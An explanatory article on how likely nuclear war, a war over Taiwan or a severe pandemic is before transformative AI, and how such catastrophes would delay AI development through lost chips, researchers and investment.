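# Nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes occurring before transformative AI

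## What the question is and why most AI forecasts leave it out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most human work for no more than it costs to employ people. Many published forecasts of its arrival assume that no major disruption happens first. But a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could deprive AI development of some of the factories, researchers and investment it needs. Specialists in global risk estimate the chances of war and disease, and AI forecasters extrapolate trends in computing and software, but comparatively few people have combined the two to estimate how likely such a disruption is and how long it would delay transformative AI.

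Catastrophes that AI systems bring about on their own are a separate subject, because AI is then the cause of the disaster rather than something the disaster disrupts. The two subjects overlap, however, since progress in AI could make a war between great powers more likely or help someone engineer a pathogen, and the resulting disaster could still come before transformative AI.

### The condition behind the dates

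AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it describes the survey as the largest and longest-running of its kind. The central question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The survey asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This standard is stricter than the one for transformative AI because it covers every task, but looser because the machines need only be possible and need not have changed anything yet.

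In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. The abstract of the resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), begins its main forecast with the condition "If science continues undisrupted". The researchers' forecast dates therefore assume that scientific activity suffers no major negative disruption, and they don't reflect how likely such a disruption is.

AI Impacts published another round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The new date very probably carries the same condition as the old one. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey with almost all questions unchanged in 2022 and again in 2023, according to its *2022 Expert Survey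 on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers have a strong reason to keep the wording, because trends across rounds mean little if it changes. This is an inference from the earlier rounds, not confirmed from the new questionnaire, and the wording may have changed. When a separate team followed up the 2016 survey in 2019, it altered many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

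Forecasters who build models attach conditions too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates between late 2027 and early 2030 for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Read literally, that condition rules out a war or a depression as well as a government-ordered pause. By November 2026, several prominent voices in AI safety had moved the timing of their most extreme fears from perhaps a decade away to the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

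What the condition does to a forecast is a matter of simple probability. Let F be the chance of high-level machine intelligence by some year if no disruption occurs before then, q the chance that a disruption does occur, and G the chance that the machines arrive by that year all the same. The unconditional chance is

(1 − q) × F + q × G.

As an invented example, if F is 50%, q is 10% and G is 30%, the result is 48%, so leaving out the disruption overstates the probability by two percentage points. If F is still 50% but q is 40% and G is 5%, the result is 32%, and the usual median date is no longer the median. Whether the omission matters therefore depends on q and G, which surveys of AI researchers do not provide.

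There are decent reasons for leaving catastrophes out of AI forecasts. Machine-learning researchers have no special insight into nuclear deterrence or virology. If each respondent included a guess about war without saying so, nobody could tell whether a later date reflected doubts about the technology or pessimism about geopolitics. The condition keeps the two separate, but people introduce an error when they later repeat the date without it. One exception is the estimate by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, which includes separate terms for derailment by war, pandemic and depression.

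### Defeaters and speed bumps

The philosopher David Chalmers gave an early and careful statement of the problem in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). The paper sets out the case for an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines soon far surpass human intelligence. The argument has three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow; and if that exists, superintelligence will follow, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers added a rough time and the words "absent defeaters" to each premise.

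Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". The definition rests on the idea that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. There are therefore two kinds of defeater. Motivational defeaters are failures of will, in which people lose interest in building AI or actively stop others from building it. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, among which Chalmers included disasters and shortages of resources. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because his conclusion would have been nearly trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

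Chalmers's example of a disaster is a nuclear war, which "might set back our technological capacity enormously". Later in the paper he writes that he cannot exclude that global warfare, or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, will stop technological progress entirely before AI arrives. He doesn't say whether he expects a setback or a complete stop, and he gives no numerical probability for disasters. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, and finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a motivational defeater in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the shortened forecasts of November 2026, when he notes that collective action by laboratories or governments to limit the pace would lengthen the timelines.

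Chalmers held that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude defeaters, although people might argue on other grounds about how likely they are. A better model of computing trends therefore does not change the estimated chance of a war. He also admitted that the line is blurry between circumstances that keep people from using a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it. The distinction made little difference for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for estimating a delay. Engineers who are merely cut off from electricity or materials can start again when supplies return, whereas a society that has lost the ability to make chips must first recover it.

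Chalmers was also considering a longer time scale than current forecasters do. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, which was deliberately cautious, and even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to a large one over centuries. If a forecaster expects transformative AI within three years, a catastrophe would have to happen in that time to come first.

*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists societal collapse among possible "speed bumps" on the way to AI. The term suggests that collapse would delay AI rather than prevent it, but one list entry is too little evidence to conclude that they held that view.

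### Three levels of severity

A blockade of one island and the end of industrial civilization are both called catastrophes, but they would affect AI quite differently. The relevant difference is how much of the world's industry would keep running.

| Level | Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regional shock | A disaster destroys or cuts off one region while the world's industry goes on | A blockade that closes Taiwan's chip factories |
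| 2 | Global catastrophe | A disaster kills at least tens of millions of people, or does comparable damage worldwide, and industry survives somewhere | A pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918 |
| 3 | Collapse | Industrial production ends worldwide, and some people survive | A nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter that ruins harvests and brings down industry everywhere |

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from cities burned in a nuclear war. Survey designers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe, some at tens of millions of deaths and others at a tenth of humanity, so a probability of global catastrophe means little without its threshold.

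An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, lies beyond this scale. A collapse is existential only if survivors can never rebuild.

The levels are ordered by damage to the world as a whole, which may not match the damage to AI. A blockade of Taiwan might stop most of the supply of the chips that AI companies want, even if it killed few people. A repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic would kill tens of millions and could leave every chip factory intact.

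### What a catastrophe can take away

AI progress depends on chips, people and money, and a catastrophe can strike any of them without touching the others.

Chips supply compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems. They are made in factories called fabs, which build up circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers, over hundreds of steps and in rooms almost free of dust. Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. Printing their finest patterns requires EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Relying on so few suppliers is efficient in peacetime, but if a disaster stops one of them from operating, its customers have no alternative.

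Developers use most of their best chips to serve existing models to customers and to train new ones. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips in a data centre process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, and at each step the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Engineers save copies as they go, so a power cut sets them back some hours or days, and they resume from the last copy. Losing the data centre is much worse because the chips are lost too, and a chip factory has to make new ones.

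The distinction between chips already installed and chips not yet made matters throughout this subject. If every leading-edge fab stopped tomorrow, developers could keep training models in existing data centres for as long as the hardware lasted and the electricity held, but their compute would stop growing. A strike on the data centres or the power grid would take away today's compute but leave the means to replace it.

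AI development depends on researchers for algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that let the same compute yield a more capable system. This progress could continue for a time without new chips. AI development also depends on the tacit knowledge of engineers and technicians, especially in chip factories. People pass on this skill by working together, and documents don't capture it. A company whose blueprints survive a disaster can still have nobody left alive who can get a production line to work.

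AI development relies on investors who expect a fairly orderly future, because developers spend money years before they see most of the return. A financial crash could halt the construction of data centres even if no equipment were damaged. But a government that believes it is in danger may pay for computing that no private investor would have bought.

### Coming first, causing delay, preventing for good

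People who ask whether a catastrophe will "stop AI" are usually asking three questions at once: whether a catastrophe will happen before transformative AI, whether it would delay AI and by how much, and whether it would prevent AI permanently.

Whether a catastrophe happens before transformative AI depends on two uncertain dates. The basic quantity for estimating the catastrophe's date is the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Estimates of hazard rates come from historical frequencies, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). AI timelines are forecasts of the other date. A forecaster who halves the expected wait for AI also roughly halves the chance that a rare catastrophe happens first, even if the hazard rate has not changed.

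A catastrophe's delay is the number of years by which it moves the arrival of transformative AI. The delay can be close to zero, or even negative if a frightened government spends heavily on computing. Suppose transformative AI would have arrived in 2032, but a war in 2029 delays it by five years, to 2037. A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 would be wrong because of the war, but a forecast of transformative AI by 2040 would still be right. Derailment means that a catastrophe delays transformative AI past a stated date, so its probability depends on the date chosen. Two authors who agree about every war and pandemic can therefore give very different probabilities of derailment if they choose different dates.

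Permanently preventing transformative AI would take far more. Either human extinction or a collapse from which no later society regained industry and computing would do it. Judging whether a collapse would last requires evidence about which fuels and metals survivors could still reach, which books and machines would remain, and how many people would be left to use them. Hazard rates and studies of chip supply cannot settle that question. A very long delay would not count as permanent prevention. If survivors needed five hundred years to make chips again, transformative AI would still come, though nobody alive today would see it.

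Confusing these outcomes leads to bad arguments in both directions. A substantial chance of nuclear war this century doesn't imply that AI will probably never arrive, because most wars, even terrible ones, would leave industry running somewhere. And even if somebody would almost certainly rebuild eventually, the catastrophe would still matter to a forecast about the 2030s.

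## How likely a nuclear war or a war between great powers is

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so there is very little data for estimating the chance of another attack. Analysts make estimates by counting near misses and years without an attack, by breaking the path to war into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by surveying specialists and good forecasters. The medians of two recent surveys imply a yearly chance of about 0.05% to 0.25% for a nuclear war that kills at least ten million people. Fighting between great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) is several times as likely, because most such fighting would probably not become a nuclear catastrophe.

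### Eighty quiet years and the near misses

By the end of 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. If the chance of an attack were h every year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be (1 − h)^81.

| Assumed chance of nuclear use per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record practically rules out a yearly chance of 10% and makes 4% hard to believe. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest rate compatible with n trials without an event, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which here is 3.7% a year. The record is weak evidence for choosing between lower rates, even ones that differ tenfold. It is only about twice as likely under a rate of 0.1% as under a rate of 1%, so someone who found those two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now favour the lower one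 by about two to one. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, so it treats 1962 as no more dangerous than 1995.

Forecasters disagree about which past events to count when estimating the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament on global catastrophes most often used a base rate of zero, because the 1945 bombings killed far too few people to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded the Second World War as an exception. One team noted that such choices changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

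Near misses also provide evidence, though of poor quality. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), a set of slides by Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, lists the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Ukraine war in 2022. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

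To estimate a yearly risk from such a list, an analyst has to judge how dangerous each incident was. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been ten serious near misses and that each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The yearly risk was then about 0.6%, and the world had a 60% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all ten. At 1% each, the yearly risk falls to 0.12%. If all ten had been as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was, the chance of avoiding war would have been under 2%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against there having been many extremely dangerous crises, but it is quite compatible with there having been one. Some incidents may still be classified, so the list is probably incomplete.

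### From crisis to nuclear war

A fault tree starts from an outcome, works back through the events that could produce it, and assigns each a probability. Bunn sets out the main path as peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires one more step, escalation from a first use to the destruction of cities. For a single path, the yearly risk is

crises per year × P(conflict, given a crisis) × P(nuclear use, given a conflict) × P(escalation, given nuclear use).

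With one crisis every five years and invented chances of 10%, 5% and 20% for the later steps, the estimated probability is 0.02% a year. Doubling those three chances raises it to 0.16%, eight times as much. None of the doubled values is absurd, so a probability tree can look precise even when modest errors in its inputs multiply into a large error in the result.

History provides some evidence of how often crises occur and how often they lead to fighting, but almost none about the last two steps, because no fighting between nuclear-armed states has gone that far. The steps also depend on one another. Bunn, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, notes that an accidental detonation or launch is both more likely to happen and more likely to escalate during a crisis. Multiplying the average probabilities of each step ignores this dependence and so underestimates the risk.

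A complete tree also needs branches for a strike that leaders order because of a false alarm and a launch by a field commander without permission. Bunn also distinguishes several motives for deliberate first use. A leader may expect an imminent attack, fear losing weapons that an enemy could destroy, or hope that a limited strike will end a war the country is losing without provoking a devastating reply.

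Probability trees still help show where people disagree. Two people whose final estimates differ tenfold may agree on how often crises happen and disagree only about whether leaders would stop after the first nuclear explosion.

### What experts and superforecasters estimate

The 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, and its organisers published the results in 2023. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, explained their reasoning in writing, tried to persuade each other and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They hoped the experts and superforecasters would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not in most risk categories.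 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes, including AI, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

The main nuclear question covered only events in which nuclear weapons killed more than 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, within five years. In a later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Bridget Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used a lower threshold of ten million deaths within five years. They asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability of such an event by 2045. The median respondent spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

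A probability P over n years is equivalent to a constant yearly probability of h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For example, a 5% chance over the roughly 21 years to 2045 is equivalent to 0.24% a year.

| Survey | Group | Event | Median forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050, 4% by 2100 | 0.05–0.06% |
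| Same | 13 nuclear experts | Same | 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050, 8% by 2100 | 0.11–0.12% |
| Same | 37 superforecasters | One nuclear attack kills over 1,000 people | 4% by 2030 | 0.5% |
| Same | 4 nuclear experts | Same | 4.5% by 2030 | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million people die | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Same | 110 nuclear experts | Same | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
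| Same | 401 members of the US public | Same | 10% by 2045 | 0.5% |

The superforecasters' estimates are hard to reconcile. Both surveys imply a rate of about 0.05% a year, although one used a threshold of ten million deaths and the other 800 million. The rate for the lower threshold should be clearly higher, because it also includes every war that meets the higher one. The surveys had different participants and dates, and the 2022 group answered a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, the mismatch suggests that these medians are accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

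The experts in the 2024 survey disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or about 0.05% to 1% a year. Earlier experts were more pessimistic. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar in which 79 specialists gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which is consistent with the forecast because a 20% chance of an attack implies an 80% chance of none.

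The reasons experts give higher forecasts than superforecasters are only partly clear. In the tournament's written explanations, participants with high forecasts gave more weight to Cold War near misses and to leaders' failings during them. In the 2024 survey, participants with low forecasts stressed the long absence of nuclear use and the deterrent effect of mutual destruction, and some thought that ten million deaths would require large-scale attacks on cities. Experts and superforecasters differ most on inadvertent nuclear attacks, in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack and launches in response. The median forecast for such an attack before 2030 was 1.3% among experts and 0.1% among superforecasters.

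Nuclear winter matters more at higher death tolls. The two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of two on the chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity. They differed by a factor of more than seven on the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.55% and 0.074%. The organisers suggest that the groups may disagree more about the climate after a nuclear war than about how likely one is.

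Two other explanations account for the gap between the groups less well. The groups did not differ significantly in their stated views on whether deterrence is fragile. The superforecasters also knew what the experts thought, since they predicted the experts' median forecast of catastrophe better than the experts did. Neither group has a track record on this kind of question, so the range between their forecasts is a fairer summary than either forecast alone. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events that resolved within a few years, and people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to specialize in it.

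The survey also gives rough values for the fault tree's last step. Williams and colleagues asked respondents how they would change their forecasts if a state deliberately used a nuclear weapon before 2030. The median expert would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 4 and the median superforecaster by 6.7. Multiplying each group's median forecast by its factor gives about a 20% chance of more than ten million deaths by 2045 for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought a first use would probably not lead to catastrophe.

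Respondents considered fighting between nuclear-armed states much more likely than a nuclear catastrophe. The next table gives their median estimates for conflicts with at least 500 deaths before 2030. The yearly rates assume a period of just over five years.

| Conflict | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' multiplier for nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | 5% (1% a year) | 1.8% (0.3% a year) | 3.1 |
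| Russia and another NATO member | 10% (2% a year) | 5.5% (1.1% a year) | 3 |
| China and the United States | 10% (2% a year) | 6% (1.2% a year) | 1.8 |
| India and Pakistan | 20% (4% a year) | 6.5% (1.3% a year) | 1.4 |

Adding the rows together could count the same war more than once, because a single war could satisfy several of them. The multipliers also reflect more than causal effects. A forecaster who learned of a Russian-American clash would raise their estimate partly because the clash would show how bad relations had become.

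### The position in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but Washington was not interested while China was expanding its arsenal, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. The article also says that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no arms control treaties or tacit understandings and were not negotiating new ones. On the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which ended in August.

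President Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. Kommersant's *Три в уме* cites estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia has 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article by Ekaterina Blinova (2026) for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The statement repeats an old formula and doesn't limit any weapons.

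The war in Ukraine continued, and tension spread to the Baltic, where a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland in late November. A senior Russian diplomat then accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war", according to Jason Lemon's *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* (2026) in Newsweek. A day earlier, the American envoy Jared Kushner had said that Putin had assured negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. On 3 December the Kremlin accused France and Britain of planning a nuclear war, according to Al Bayan's *تصعيد جديد بين روسيا وأوروبا.. الكرملين يتحدث عن مخطط لحرب نووية* (2026). Such warnings are weak evidence about Russian intentions, because Moscow gains from frightening Ukraine's supporters whether or not it means to act. In the same week, Ukrinform's *Оцінка НАТО щодо військової загрози з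 боку Росії на найближчий рік* (2026) reported that NATO had not changed its assessment of whether Russia would launch a conventional attack on the alliance within a year.

In his September assessment, Bunn describes the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. It included their deepest strikes on each other in 50 years, but the two sides ended it. He judges that the 2025 war in Iran greatly reduced the country's nuclear capabilities, but that the war under way in 2026 has not. Iran was no longer enriching uranium but still had enough highly enriched material for several bombs. Bunn guesses that the wars have made an Iranian weapon within ten years more likely, since Iran now has more reason to want a deterrent. He uses a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war per year, or about 10% over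 a century, as an illustration, but gives no overall estimate.

All of this happened after the 2024 survey, so its numbers may be somewhat low. The survey's median expert thought that a new agreement resembling New START would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and that an Iranian bomb would raise it by 50%. Changes of that size might move an estimate from 0.24% a year to 0.3% or 0.4%, but they would not raise it to 2%.

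The Doomsday Clock doesn't help with this adjustment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets it by judging how close humanity is to destroying itself, considering climate change and other dangers as well as nuclear weapons. The time on the clock reflects the Bulletin's alarm rather than a probability, so nobody can convert it into a yearly rate.

### War over Taiwan

Respondents to the 2024 survey thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was more likely than any of the clashes in the table above. The median expert gave it a 25% chance before 2030 (about 5% a year), and the median superforecaster gave it 19% (about 4% a year). Both groups thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

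Probabilities were higher on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. The market gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a probability of around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post. The post is undated, but it gives the age of China's leader, Xi Jinping, as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. Both figures therefore imply a yearly rate of around 10% or more. Its author thought 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly, but disclaimed expertise on China.

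These forecasts concern an invasion, but China could also blockade Taiwan, seize one of its outlying islands or use other military pressure. The author doubts that the Manifold markets count such actions. A blockade may affect AI development about as much as an invasion would, because it could also stop chip exports. The chance of some interruption to Taiwan's chip supply must therefore be at least somewhat higher than the chance of an invasion. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, which doesn't mean that an invasion is scheduled for that year.

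The survey and market estimates of the risk are all several per cent a year, far above the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They all predate the November summit in Shenzhen, so in late 2026 they are a starting point and may be out of date.

### Whether approaching transformative AI makes war more likely

China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and the forum post argues that AI forecasters neglect this possibility. AI could also motivate a war. If one country is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage, a rival may prefer to fight before it is overtaken, in what strategists call a preventive war.

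Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state seeking sole control of vastly superior AI threatens its rivals' security. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage its AI projects, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expect it to be stabilising, since a state that anticipates sabotage has less reason to race for dominance.

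Ben Thompson applies similar reasoning to Taiwan in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026). AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in one place, and Chinese missiles could destroy them without an invasion. Most belong to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. Thompson argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC. He therefore wants China to keep buying American chips and to be allowed to order from TSMC, so that an attack would hurt China too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling chips to China and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

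*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China has a reason to attack Taiwan early if it intends to attack at all. The world's need for Taiwanese chips, which China shared, supposedly protected the island for years, but American export controls have weakened that protection by cutting China off from the best ones. An attack would hurt American AI most while the United States still depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but the United States is unlikely to be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

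The argument has a simple structure. Let p be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that it will suffer a decisive defeat in AI if it waits, r the fraction of that chance that an attack would remove, L the loss from such a defeat, and C the cost of the war. An attack looks worthwhile when

p × r × L > C.

Being overtaken has to look more than four times as bad as the war if Chinese leaders put both p and r at 50%, and more than fifty times as bad if they put p at 10% and r at 20%.

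Critics can dispute every term. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves doubt that Beijing expects human-level AI soon. When the two wrote, Chinese laboratories were only months behind American ones and Chinese policy favoured practical uses in industry and the military, so p may be low. As for C, China's fragile economy and its armed forces' corruption scandals and lack of combat experience make a war more daunting, even before the risk of nuclear retaliation. China could also slow a rival with less harm to itself, for example by restricting exports of rare earth metals. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick conclude that politics will remain the main influence on Chinese decisions about Taiwan.

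The weakest term is probably r. Destroying chip factories only prevents future chips from being made. If transformative AI were only months away, that would be too late to stop it, and China would have to attack data centres in the United States. Attacking Taiwan several years earlier would help China more, but its leaders would then have less reason to believe that a decisive advantage was coming.

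Deterrence by sabotage is also difficult because each side needs to know how close the other is to transformative AI, and outsiders can count missiles more easily than they can judge an unreleased AI model. A government could act too late, or strike because of a false alarm. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, though Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. States have been more willing to strike weak opponents than strong ones, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

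AI could also change the risk in other ways. Bunn notes that it may speed up battles, worsen decisions or make a country's nuclear forces easier to attack, but may also help negotiators resolve a crisis. He thinks most of these effects are still poorly understood. Nobody yet knows how much AI should add to the yearly estimates. But if the preventive motive is real, the yearly risk is not constant. Short AI timelines would then leave fewer years in which a war could happen before transformative AI, but each year may be more dangerous than the surveys suggest.

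## How likely pandemics are and what they do to AI development

Most estimates put the chance of a natural pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 between 1% and 4% a year, several times the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. But COVID-19 killed millions of people without visibly slowing AI development. Pandemics that could delay transformative AI are rarer and deadlier, and estimates of their likelihood are much less reliable.

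### Four centuries of natural epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 476 epidemics since 1600 and based their main analysis on the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945. They excluded later ones because vaccines and drugs ended many of them. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. Only 182 of the epidemics had usable death counts, and the historical record suggests that nearly all the others were small.

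A generalized Pareto distribution fits these intensities well. For severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding an intensity i is proportional to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. Extreme epidemics are therefore much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

To get a yearly risk, Marani and colleagues combined the curve with the number of epidemics that begin each year. If P(i) is the chance that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, and n epidemics start in a year, the chance that at least one exceeds i is

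1 − P(i)^n.

On the fitted curve, about 0.35% of epidemics reach the intensity of the 1918 flu. Averaging over the actual numbers of epidemics from 2000 to 2019 gives a 0.25% chance a year of an epidemic that intense.

| Event | Deaths per thousand people per year | Average interval | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, by deaths reported up to mid-2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths, as if nobody had tried to contain it | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% |
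| Influenza of 1918 | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% |
| Influenza of 1918, if new diseases emerged three times as often | 5.7 | 127 years | 0.8% |

The first row probably overstates the risk of another COVID-19, because official counts missed many deaths. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which makes the pandemic about three times as intense as the official counts implied. On the same curve, a pandemic of that intensity occurs roughly every 110 years, a 0.9% chance each year.

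The method assumes that the distribution of intensities has stayed the same for four centuries and that only the number of epidemics changes. Modern medicine should make a given pathogen less deadly than it would have been in 1700, while air travel should spread it faster, and nobody knows the net effect. Marani and colleagues give a range of 332 to 489 years for the interval between events like 1918, but that range reflects errors in the historical death counts, not the chance that the curve itself is wrong. The 1918 influenza was the most intense event on record, so any rate for something worse is an extrapolation. In a conference abstract, they put the interval for a pandemic that kills most of humanity at less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics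 is more uncertain than the historical record suggests.

The rates in the table may also be too high because of a coding mistake. Likelier's *next pandemic death*, a web page, mentions a 2023 correction for a mistake that had inflated the probabilities. The page is a poor source. It is anonymous, and it claims that estimates published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, support a range of 0.5% to 1.5% a year for a pandemic with over a million deaths, when the Center's own figures are higher.

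Those other estimates come from simulations of how diseases jump from animals to people and spread. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) puts the annual chance of a pandemic with the mortality of COVID-19 at 2% to 3%. The Center for Global Development gives 4.2% a year for a respiratory pandemic that kills about ten million people, and regards its figures as a lower bound on epidemic risk because they cover only some natural pathogens. Two quite different methods therefore agree to within a factor of about five on the rate of pandemics like COVID-19, but we have no similar check on the rate of much deadlier ones.

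AI forecasts have sometimes used the higher rates without making this clear. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give an 18% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 within 20 years, based on a rate of 1% a year. That rate assumes that new diseases already emerge three times as often as they did from 2000 to 2019. Marani and colleagues expected such an increase to take decades, if it came at all, and their rate for the present gives a 5% chance over 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also write that the risk of natural pandemics is higher than ever, but the paper they rely on puts the risk of a pandemic like that of 1918 at about a quarter of its 1918 level.

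### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people have altered or built. Many forecasts cover the broader category of human-caused epidemics, which includes accidental leaks from laboratories. There are no past cases of engineered pandemics, so estimates of their likelihood come almost entirely from judgement.

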